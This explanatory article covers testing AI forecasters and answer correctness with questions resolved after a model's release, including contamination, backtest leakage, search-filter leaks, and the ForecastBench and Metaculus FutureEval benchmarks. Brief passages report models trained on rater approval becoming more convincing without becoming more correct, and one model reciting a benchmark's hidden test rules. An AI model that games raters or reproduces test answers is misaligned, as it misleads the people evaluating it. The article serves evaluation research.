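# Testing AI answers with questions whose outcomes arrive after the model's release

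## Why a correctness check needs answers the model could not have seen

A post-release question is a test question whose answer did not exist, or was not public, until after the release of the AI model being tested. A model is released when its developer makes a fixed version available, with weights (the billions of numbers set by training) that no longer change. A language model can answer an older question correctly by working the answer out or by reproducing it from its training text, and the answer rarely shows which it did. Training text that predates an event cannot contain its outcome, so researchers use post-release questions to measure how often a model is right and to check whether the answers people approve of are correct.

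A forecast about a Nigerian university strike shows why the check is useful. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 whether the Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike between 15 October and 31 December 2025 and continue it for at least seven days. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, but this didn't count because it started two days before the window opened. The model, which could search a frozen collection of web pages from that period, put the probability of a qualifying strike at 72% in one run and 75% in a second.

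The rationale, the written reasoning that accompanies a forecast, was orderly. It included the facts that the current strike fell outside the window and that the 2022 strike had lasted about eight months. It gave the union's announced sequence of ultimatum, warning strike and indefinite strike, and quoted the union president's promise that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". It also listed the evidence against a strike, including progress on five of the union's seven demands. A rater reading it that week would have had little reason to mark it down. But no qualifying strike took place. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government on 23 December that included a 40% pay rise.

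At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet after the two weeks to decide when an indefinite strike should begin. The model found this remark in its searches and paraphrased it in its working notes but left it out of the final rationale, and the rater could not have noticed the omission. FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word*, a plain-language account from the company where Liptay and colleagues work, treats the case as gullibility and holds that people easily recognise such statements as bargaining. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, but a stronger forecasting system built by the company put the probability of the strike at only 30% using evidence from before the outcome.

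A single outcome does not refute a forecast of 72%, since events with that probability should fail to happen 28% of the time. Forecasters therefore average the Brier score over many questions. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The strike did not happen, so a forecast of 72% scores 0.52 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.09. When expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of the model's worst-scoring forecasts, they found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 and judged most of the 130 to be of high quality. Some of the bad scores were presumably bad luck, but other forecasts may have had faults that no reader could find in the text.

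The strike forecast was also a backtest, meaning that the question had already resolved and the model was meant to use only what people knew at an earlier date. This assumes that the model's training text ended before the question opened, an assumption that isn't needed when the outcome arrives after the model's release.

### Approval and correctness

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, a program runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its weights so that it gets a little better at predicting each next fragment. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including one that is wrong. Post-training then trains it to answer questions. In a widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model towards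 answers that the second model scores highly. For some tasks, chiefly code and mathematics, a program can grade the answers instead. For most others, the training signal is a human rater's judgement that an answer is correct or good, made before anyone knows the outcome.

When raters can check an answer, they tend to approve it only if it is correct. Someone who speaks French, for example, can tell whether a French translation is right. On a question about next quarter's inflation, or a long argument in an unfamiliar field, raters have to rely on signs such as fluency, detail and confidence, so training on their judgements rewards those signs as well as correctness. An experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that such training can make a model's answers more convincing to raters without making them correct more often.

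The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approved. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged which AI models had correctly solved a set of digital circuit problems. On seven problems where no model matched the official solution, 68% of the students' judgements labelled a wrong answer as correct. *Human-AI Interaction* attributes this to how plausible the explanations were. The format may also have contributed, because students who have to say which model was right may feel obliged to name one.

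A more controlled experiment had a similar result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people predictions from GPT-4o and had them predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a written explanation. The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their accuracy. The experimenters could see this effect because they had the true outcomes. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that most fields have no clear truth to check a detailed or persuasive explanation against.

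### Contamination and the ageing of answer keys

For years, most AI benchmarks have checked correctness by comparing a model's answers with an answer key. Their weakness is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) treats contamination as one form of leakage, which covers any route by which information about the answer reaches the model before it answers, including search results and the wording of the question.

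*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that test questions get into training data: benchmark files in public code repositories, blog posts and teaching materials that walk through the solutions, question-and-answer collections for post-training, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score. Filters that remove exact copies help only in part, because they miss paraphrases and near-duplicates.

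*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how far benchmark leakage had gone by November 2026 in four public base models, which are models as they stand after pre-training. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and the experimenters let it keep generating text after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote further questions from the same test set, in order and with their answers, none of which were in the input. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems from 2021, it reproduced 96% of the problems with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

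The model scored 100 on HumanEval, but marking every leaked problem wrong lowered its score to 3.66. That score comes from the six problems the model did not recite, all of which it solved, so it should not be read as the model's true ability. The other 158 correct answers are not evidence for or against its programming skill. Contamination is not always this severe. Averaged over twenty benchmarks, the same adjustment lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's score by 1.5 points and ERNIE's by 16.6, which moved ERNIE from first to last among the four models.

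Traces of test material also turn up after post-training. One task in a benchmark for AI agents calls for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but specifies no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. The model could have guessed these ranges, since choral writing has conventional ones. But across 66 tasks, the same kind of prompt led it to list apparent hidden rules for 34, compared with 6 for its predecessor.

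An answer key stays the same while each new model trains on a later and usually larger collection of text. Every year adds copies, discussions and worked solutions of the same questions. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a finding from the 2023 report on Llama 2 that more than 16% of the questions in the widely used test MMLU were contaminated. It also cites controlled experiments in which larger models gained disproportionately from such exposure. Questions can become unsuitable for new models within months. Liptay and colleagues could use their questions from October 2025 on Claude Opus 4.6, but the forecasts of Claude Opus 4.7, which had training data up to January 2026, appeared to draw on later knowledge.

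That January date is a knowledge cutoff, the approximate date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) advises against treating the cutoff as a guarantee and gives the release date as the strict upper limit on what training could have put into the weights.

Some benchmarks regularly replace their questions with newer material. Tan, Li and Shen (2026) do this with freshly published text in *Uncheatable Eval*, but they caution that recent publication alone does not make a test clean. A page published yesterday may restate a problem that has circulated for decades, so the answer itself has to be new.

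### Unseen and judge-independent

A question is unseen if the model's training data could not have contained the answer. This is easy to confuse with being judge-independent, which means that an event, a measurement or a mechanical check, rather than a person's opinion, determines whether an answer is correct.

HumanEval doesn't rely on a judge's opinion, because a program marks the model's code by running it against a set of tests. But ERNIE had already seen much of HumanEval, so even a perfect score carried almost no information.

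A model cannot have memorised an answer to a newly written essay question, but the mark depends on who reads the essay. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran what amounts to a large and expensive version of this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers, who each spent about a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned research idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Nobody could have memorised the results, because the experiments had not taken place. Before the work began, expert reviewers rated the likely effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.0 out of 10 on average and that of the human ideas at 4.8. Afterwards, reviewers who saw the finished papers gave the AI ideas 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The larger fall for the AI ideas is statistically significant, but the final difference between the two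 groups, with only 43 projects, is not.

So even specialists' approval of a plan was a poor guide to how well it would work. This is among the better evidence that approval is an unreliable sign of correctness for experts as well as for students. The later scores are still opinions, however. The effectiveness rating for one AI proposal, a method for correcting a model's overconfidence called Differential Confidence Mapping, fell from 5.0 to 2.3. In the main comparison the method's best Brier score was 0.151, level with one standard technique and behind another at 0.141, and a variant tested separately reached 0.147. Those measurements don't depend on who judges them, but the 2.3 is a handful of reviewers' opinion, based on the measurements and whatever else they considered, and a different panel might have settled on 3.

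A test can use new text and no rater and still reveal little about correctness. Tan and colleagues score a model by how well it predicts newly published text, using the probabilities the model assigns. But some of that text is fiction, and a model scores well by predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. A correctness check has to compare the model's answer with the fact the question asks about.

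### Three kinds of post-release question

Forecasting questions are about events that have not happened when the model answers, such as a strike or an election. Other questions are about existing but unpublished results, such as the outcome of a finished experiment or the solution to a mathematics problem whose author is keeping it private. A third group is about facts that became true or known after the release date, such as the name of a new minister. The model has to find these facts by searching or by reading a document supplied with the question.

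Because these questions are new, their answers were not in the model's training data, though they can still leak in through a search tool. The check's independence from a judge has to come from how the question is settled. Resolution means settling a question's answer from a named source under rules written beforehand. For the strike, the rules required an official announcement by the union's national leadership and reports from at least two reputable Nigerian outlets, and they defined seven days as 168 uninterrupted hours.

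The tester also needs to protect the answer from later editing by locking it, which means recording it with a time stamp before the question resolves and leaving it unchanged. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) evaluates a tool for spotting new research fields early. It keeps locked predictions separate from its tests on the years 2017 to 2022, because the tool's developers knew the outcomes of those years while they were building it. It presents the locked predictions as the only results that readers do not have to take on trust.

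Paleka and colleagues say the gold standard for testing forecasters is to give the system unresolved questions, wait for the outcomes, and score the answers. For a human comparison, testers often turn to superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, who can answer the same questions on the same day. The outcomes can take months or years to arrive, so researchers who need a result sooner run backtests, which use questions that have already been resolved, and rely on a cutoff date to keep the outcomes out of the model.

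## What the release date guarantees and how the guarantee fails

Six dates matter in a test with a post-release question. Suppose a tester asks Claude Fable 5.1 how likely a parliament is to pass a certain budget bill by 31 October. Anthropic's documentation page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026. The first two dates below are real and the other four are hypothetical.

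| Step | Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | June | The training data ends, by the developer's account |
| Release | 1 September | The developer makes a fixed version available |
| Question written | 10 September | The tester sets the wording, the deadline and the source that will settle the answer |
| Answer locked | 11 September | The tester records the model's probability with a time stamp |
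| Outcome | 22 October | Parliament passes the bill |
| Resolution | 24 October | The tester finds the result in the official gazette and settles the question |

The outcome has to come after the model's release, so that it can't be in the weights, and after the answer is locked, so that the model can't look it up. Locking the answer before the question formally resolves isn't quite enough, because the outcome may already be public. On 23 October, for example, a model with a search tool could have found the vote in the news while the question was still formally open. The tester can safely write the question before the release, as long as the outcome is still to come.

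### Release date and stated cutoff

The weights of a released model version no longer change, so they cannot contain information from after the release date. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a tester can keep a copy of the files and be certain the weights haven't changed.

The stated training cutoff is a weaker assurance than the release date because developers publish it for another purpose. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs to warn users that a model may not be aware of later events, which is different from promising that no later text went into training. Paleka and colleagues add that the date may refer only to pre-training, while some of the human preference data used in post-training comes from later. Some developers give no date. For example, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists none for DeepSeek-V3.2.

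Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's text) that gave its cutoff as November 2023, and it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. The meeting was not public until 8 November. However, in October the press had discussed a possible visit, and Paleka and colleagues concede that the model could have guessed the most likely date.

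Testers can also estimate a cutoff from a model's answers. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) put 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to a large set of models and looked for the dates when each model's accuracy dropped. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff, while the model's own output put its cutoff at September 2021. An early drop doesn't harm a forecasting test, because the model has less knowledge of recent events than its stated cutoff implies. Knowledge from after the stated cutoff could compromise the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a stated cutoff of September 2021, but its accuracy fell that month and again in April 2022, which suggests that it had some knowledge of the seven months in between.

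Paleka and colleagues therefore advise leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. They also note that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the buffer ends at about the release date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, a gap of four to five months. The gap for Claude Fable 5.1 is two to three months.

### What can still get in after release

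The guarantee covers only the model's weights, and most people use a model through a product that adds other text to their question. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported copy of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai, whose model had a cutoff of November 2024. The prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025, so a question about the inauguration would have tested the model's ability to read its prompt. Testers can avoid this problem by querying the model directly with their own system prompt.

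A developer could also replace the model without changing its name. Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date less reliable for models available only through a vendor's interface, because nobody outside the company can inspect the weights. Paleka and colleagues are less worried, because the vast majority of vendors give each version its own name and don't change its weights. Using a dated version name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, reduces the risk, but the tester still has to trust the vendor not to change that version.

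Live search can't reveal the result of an event that hasn't happened, such as a future vote, but it can return other people's forecasts for the model to copy. It can leak the answer when the tester runs the model after the outcome, or when the answer is already on the web.

Some outcomes are nearly certain before the model's release. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, call such questions quasi-resolved and give the examples of an election with decisive polls and a lawsuit after closing arguments. The model can easily guess these outcomes from earlier text without having memorised them. Pęzik and colleagues had to discard many similar questions that a program had drafted from fresh news reports. One asked when Rosh Hashanah began in 2022, which people could have looked up in a calendar years earlier. Another, drafted from an April 2022 article, asked which horse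 had won the previous year's Grand National. The release date doesn't rule out such questions, so a tester has to read each one and consider what people already knew on that date.

### How backtests leak

A backtest can give a score the same day, but the tester has to limit the model to what people knew at the earlier date. If the model's training data extends beyond that date, the tester may tell it to disregard what came later. The prompt in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tells the model to use only information that was public before the date and to omit anything it is unsure about. Such instructions work poorly. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues on models without a reasoning step, in which telling the models to assume an earlier cutoff suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19% of cases. It is safer to drop every question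 that opened before the model's stated cutoff. In *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), this lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the benchmark from 69.2% to 52.7%.

A model that knows nothing about the period can still infer some answers, because testers include only questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a visit from a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody could know before 2040 that the answer was no. Their more realistic example is a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could include it because she had died in 2022. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was no. A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything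 about the Queen's health.

Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in published test sets. One set covered questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 3.8% of them had resolved ahead of their deadlines, so answering them required no forecasting. One question with this risk is whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In a second set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test, which makes the set smaller.

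Other testers write their questions after the events, from news reports. These reports cover things that happened more than things that predictably didn't, so questions based on them are biased in the same way. In one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers (simple programs that pick up patterns in the wording) could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The dataset's creators had added altered versions of questions with the opposite answer, but many of the questions were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimated that over 90% of the dataset was like this. Writing questions afterwards also leaves out some that people could have asked beforehand. In 2024,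 someone might have asked a forecaster to predict a company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, but if the company closed early in 2025, there will be few later articles from which to write the question.

Search is the largest source of leakage that anyone has measured directly. Many backtests rely on the date filters in Google and DuckDuckGo. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using all of them on Google and 389 on DuckDuckGo, with results limited to pages from before each question opened. A language model then graded more than 73,000 returned pages for information from after the date limit. At least one page contained a major clue from after the limit for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one revealed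 the answer outright for 41% and 55%, respectively. The grades are approximate, since the model agreed exactly with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages, but most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

The pages leaked in four ways:

- **Updated pages.** For a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile, the search returned a database first published in 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023.
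- **Surrounding content.** An article from 2016 on the same subject was clean, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** For a question on whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that contained no war.

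El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks by giving a model different selections of pages for 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages and barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. With the leakiest pages, the score was 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the difference shows the effect of leaks on questions that have them and overstates the effect on a whole test set.

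Developers of forecasting systems have responded by combining several filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that limits searches by date, uses a language model to screen the results for leaks, restricts the dates its other tools can reach, and blocks the web pages that settle the questions. Filtering can also make a model look better than it would have been at the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that removing an updated article also removes its original version, which a forecaster could have read then and which may have been misleading.

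Filtering individual pages cannot correct the order in which a search engine returns them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to dates before 2020 and found prominent results about American politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. The ranking reflects what later became important, even though the pages themselves may be old. Frozen collections of web pages have the same weakness if a live search engine ranks their contents, as El Lahib and colleagues note of an earlier benchmark by FutureSearch. An older or simpler ranking method would avoid this problem but would probably find worse evidence.

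### Measuring the leakage and correcting for it

Three studies from 2026 tried to measure how much leakage distorts results. The simplest method is to remove the suspect questions and see how the results change. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, without search, for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold. Ten were commercial cloud models, and five were small enough to run locally. On the 208 questions of the main set, the Brier score of the small models' averaged forecast was 35.8% worse than that of the cloud models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's stated cutoff, it was only 8.9% worse. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the cloud models' score worsened from 0.254 to 0.312, while the small models' score hardly changed.

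The models' ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.53, where 1 would mean an identical order. With only 94 questions, chance probably accounts for some of the change. About half of the 94 were also new to the set, but the gap still shrank to 13.4% on the 48 that came from the original 208.

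Douven attributes the shrinking gap to contamination, noting that models were more accurate on questions from before their own cutoffs. GPT-5.2, for example, was right on 78% of questions from before its cutoff and 51% of those from after. Zhang and Stadie show why such comparisons are hard to interpret. They used 1,646 market questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts on open questions. For each of five models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so the model should not have been able to memorise the outcomes. They then compared the earlier half of these questions with the later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecasts.

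Zhang and Stadie's explanation is that a model legitimately has more relevant knowledge about events shortly after its cutoff than about events a year later, which produces the same pattern as leakage. When they compared all five models over the same short period, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. The cloud models in Douven's study mostly had later cutoffs than the small ones, so fresher knowledge may explain part of the cloud models' advantage on the older questions.

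Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate skill from memory. A backtest measures the model's error with any leakage included, and nobody observes the error it would have made without leakage. If the average Brier score on the older questions is 0.15, for instance, the score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, no matter how many questions are added.

They also calculate how much a leak improves the score, assuming that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the probability the model would otherwise have given to the true outcome. The remaining distance is (1 − *w*) times the original. Because the Brier score squares the distance, the error falls to (1 − *w*)² of its original value, so the leak removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the error. For example, the 72% forecast for the Nigerian strike that never happened scored 0.52. A leak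 that moved it halfway to the truth would have made it 36%, with a score of 0.13. This removes three quarters of the error, so a faint memory is enough to distort a test. The score also improves most where the forecast would otherwise have been furthest off, so leakage hides the errors a correctness check is meant to find.

To correct a score, a tester needs an outside reference. Zhang and Stadie propose two. The first is a known cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop abruptly, so a sudden worsening at the cutoff points to leakage. The second is another model that has not seen the outcomes but whose performance changes over time as the tested model's would without leakage. The tester subtracts this model's change from the tested model's change to estimate the inflation, then adds that estimate back to the measured Brier score.

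They tested these methods on two models in which they had planted the leakage themselves. Both received further training on the same 95 million tokens (fragments of text), including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, but only the first model's reports gave the real outcomes. A single report improved the first model's Brier score on a question by about 0.01, and 64 copies improved it by 0.063. The two models' scores did not differ significantly on questions for which neither had received a report.

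The cutoff method detected the planted leakage at the right date but estimated it at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model had learned to answer no more often in general. This barely affected its performance on the older questions but worsened it on the newer ones, where "yes" was more common, and the method counted that drop as leakage too.

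Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage in one commercial model, GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that older OpenAI models had made in real time dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. However, only 60 of the questions came from before that date, and a comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller, statistically insignificant drop of 0.034. Those models had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorised some of the same outcomes, which would hide part of the effect. The apparent leakage in five other models was no longer significant after correction. The smallest effect the tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098, so some could have missed leakage as strong as that from 64 planted reports.

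An ideal reference would be a model that has never seen anything from after a given date. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used ChronoGPT, a family of such models with a separate version for the text available at the end of each year. The paper studied economic forecasting from 429 statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve. To test for memory, the researchers gave each model only the name of a past quarter and asked whether economic growth had been above 2%. They scored the answers by how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, where guessing would score 0.5.

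A ChronoGPT version whose text ended in 2011 still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards. General assumptions about dates and eras can apparently beat guessing, so a score above 0.5 doesn't prove memory. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them did significantly better than a baseline of 0.48, which came from answering each question with a ChronoGPT version whose text ended before the outcome. But the ChronoGPT models have only about 1.5 billion weights, so the difference could partly reflect size rather than memory. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared the modern models with the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose text also covers nearly all the outcomes, no difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

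They then measured whether memory improved forecasts of growth. When the modern models or the 2024 ChronoGPT read the Federal Reserve's documents, the forecast error was between 3.4% lower and 0.9% higher than with the memory-free reader. With only 50 quarters to forecast, the test could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 9%, so it could not show whether the models made modest use of their memories of the period or none at all.

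Corrections of these kinds can bring an average score or a ranking closer to what a live test would have shown, if the reference is sound. A drop at the cutoff measures leakage only around that date, and Zhang and Stadie caution against using it to adjust a score for the whole period. A correction also can't repair individual answers. If raters approved 80 of a model's answers in a backtest and 60 were correct, an estimate of the average inflation doesn't identify which of the 60 the model remembered. This seriously limits tests of whether raters approve the right answers, because a model can give an excellent rationale for an outcome it remembers. Zhang and Stadie recommend waiting for new outcomes where possible, since there is then no leakage to correct.

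### Why questions expire

Even a question that passes every check is guaranteed to be uncontaminated only for models released before its outcome. An event on 15 July 2026 could not have influenced the weights of Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so the only evidence that it didn't train on reports of the event is its stated cutoff in June. Reports of the event will be ordinary training text for a model trained the following year.

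The older model's locked answers remain valid, and a question that is still open when the next model is released can test both models, although the newer one may have been exposed to more of the news leading up to the outcome. But only twelve weeks separated the two Claude releases. Any question resolved in those weeks was no longer a guaranteed test of the new model, so the tester had to write another.

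## Forecasting questions from wording to resolution

On 4 March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded the company from government contracts. The forecasting site Metaculus asked, "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" Human forecasters answered on the main site, and AI systems answered in a tournament Metaculus ran for them from January to April.

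A usable question asks about something that will be either true or false on a stated day. This one asked whether a designation of Anthropic would be in force on 1 May, because people could argue about whether the Pentagon had "fallen out" with the company by then. The rules also had to cover the case where only part of the designation survived. The government had acted under two statutes, one for the Department of Defense and one for federal agencies in general, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The question would resolve No only if neither designation stood on 1 May, so it would still have resolved Yes if Anthropic had won a headline-making court victory over the defence designation alone.

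The rules also made this a question about legal status, so the answer was a poor guide to how much business Anthropic would do with the government. President Trump had separately told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies could have kept obeying him after the courts blocked both designations, so the question could have resolved No with Anthropic still shut out in practice.

Forecasters can get such details wrong too. One simulated the court cases on the assumption that either court could rule on both designations, and got a 14% chance of Yes. Without that assumption, the simulation gave 43%. Forecasting bots are programs that research a question and submit a probability without human help. Their makers told Metaculus that resolution rules and edge cases had caused catastrophic misses, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus's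 analysis of the tournament.

A question about a quantity needs a named source as well, because two publishers may measure the same thing differently. The tournament also asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, in dollars per gallon. Metaculus resolved the question as $4.103, using figures from the US Energy Information Administration. Another publisher's average might have differed by a few cents, which could have changed who forecast best.

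Metaculus opens a question, accepts answers for a fixed period and closes it before the outcome is known. In the bot tournament, the probability on record at closing was the locked answer. The question about Anthropic resolved Yes, so a locked answer of 43% would have a Brier score of 0.32. If the rules had not settled the case, for example because courts had issued contradictory orders, Metaculus could have annulled the question, excluding it from everyone's score.

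### ForecastBench

Writing questions like these by hand is slow, and a tester needs hundreds of them to tell skill from luck. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, automates much of the work. A program updates its question bank every night and draws a new set of questions from it every two weeks, according to *ForecastBench* (2025), a presentation by the benchmark's team.

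Half of each set consists of dataset questions, which a program makes by filling in templates from public series of figures. For example, the program might supply the company and date for a question about whether a company's share price will be higher on that date than on the day of the forecast. The figures come from ACLED, which records armed conflicts, from the economic databases DBnomics and FRED, and from Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. The same series later provides the answer, so nobody has to interpret a news report. One dataset question can require up to eight forecasts, each for a different date.

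The other half are market questions, which people wrote for forecasting platforms. ForecastBench takes them from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Each needs only one forecast. ForecastBench records the platform's price or crowd forecast for each question when it builds the set, and gives it to the forecasters.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain how to enter in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. A team asks the institute for access and receives a private folder for its forecasts. ForecastBench draws 500 questions, 250 of each type, ten days before the deadline but doesn't publish them until midnight UTC on deadline day. The team downloads the file, runs its system and uploads the forecasts by the end of that day. A day later the institute publishes every team's forecasts, so anyone can check that a team hasn't altered them. The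 first resolutions follow after 14 days, and a system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when enough outcomes have arrived to rank it.

Teams may use any method based on a language model, including search, further training and combinations of several models. Their results appear on the institute's tournament leaderboard, and a separate baseline leaderboard shows how models perform without such help. A high place on the tournament leaderboard is therefore evidence about a whole system, and the underlying model may account for only part of the result.

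### FutureEval

Metaculus tests AI forecasters in a programme called FutureEval. The programme includes a leaderboard on which many models answer with the same prompt, tournaments for outside developers' bots, and comparisons with human forecasters (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). The main tournament runs every four months and has a $50,000 prize pool.

In the Spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots faced 327 questions. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after an hour and a half. Metaculus annulled 30 questions and scored the other 297. Slightly more than half were yes-or-no questions, and the rest required a number or a choice from a list.

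Metaculus ran some of the bots itself, using the same prompt but a different model for each. These bots searched the news, then wrote down how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the question could resolve either way. The prompt included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Each bot forecast five times and submitted a combination of the results. Outside developers could improve their bots during the season, but Metaculus kept its own unchanged, so only the results from its own bots show how models compare under fixed conditions.

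For the human comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their records on the site, answered 100 of the same questions. One was too ambiguous to settle, which left 99. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts, which stayed private throughout the tournament.

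Wilson compares this team with a team of ten bots. Metaculus picked the bots by their scores on the 227 questions that only bots answered. Picking them by their scores on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

The way forecasters enter an answer can distort a comparison between bots and people. One question asked how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. A bot can send Metaculus a curve that puts all its probability on whole numbers, the only possible outcomes. A person drawing the curve on a screen has to put some probability on the values in between. The bot then scores better even if its forecast is otherwise no better. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it discovered the problem.

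### Where models stand

The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals in every season with such a comparison. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | -11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | -8.9 | No |
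| Q1 2025 | -17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | -20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of -20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. At -0.26, the difference is about 0.3%, or 69.8% instead of 70%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a gap at least this large would occur about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. The improvement since spring is also too small to be statistically significant. The large improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and before that the bots had shown no steady progress.

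The best individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot on the shared questions. In summer only four did, although professionals still took six of the top ten places. Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places there in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems, but a year earlier he argued that language models could not compete with the best people.

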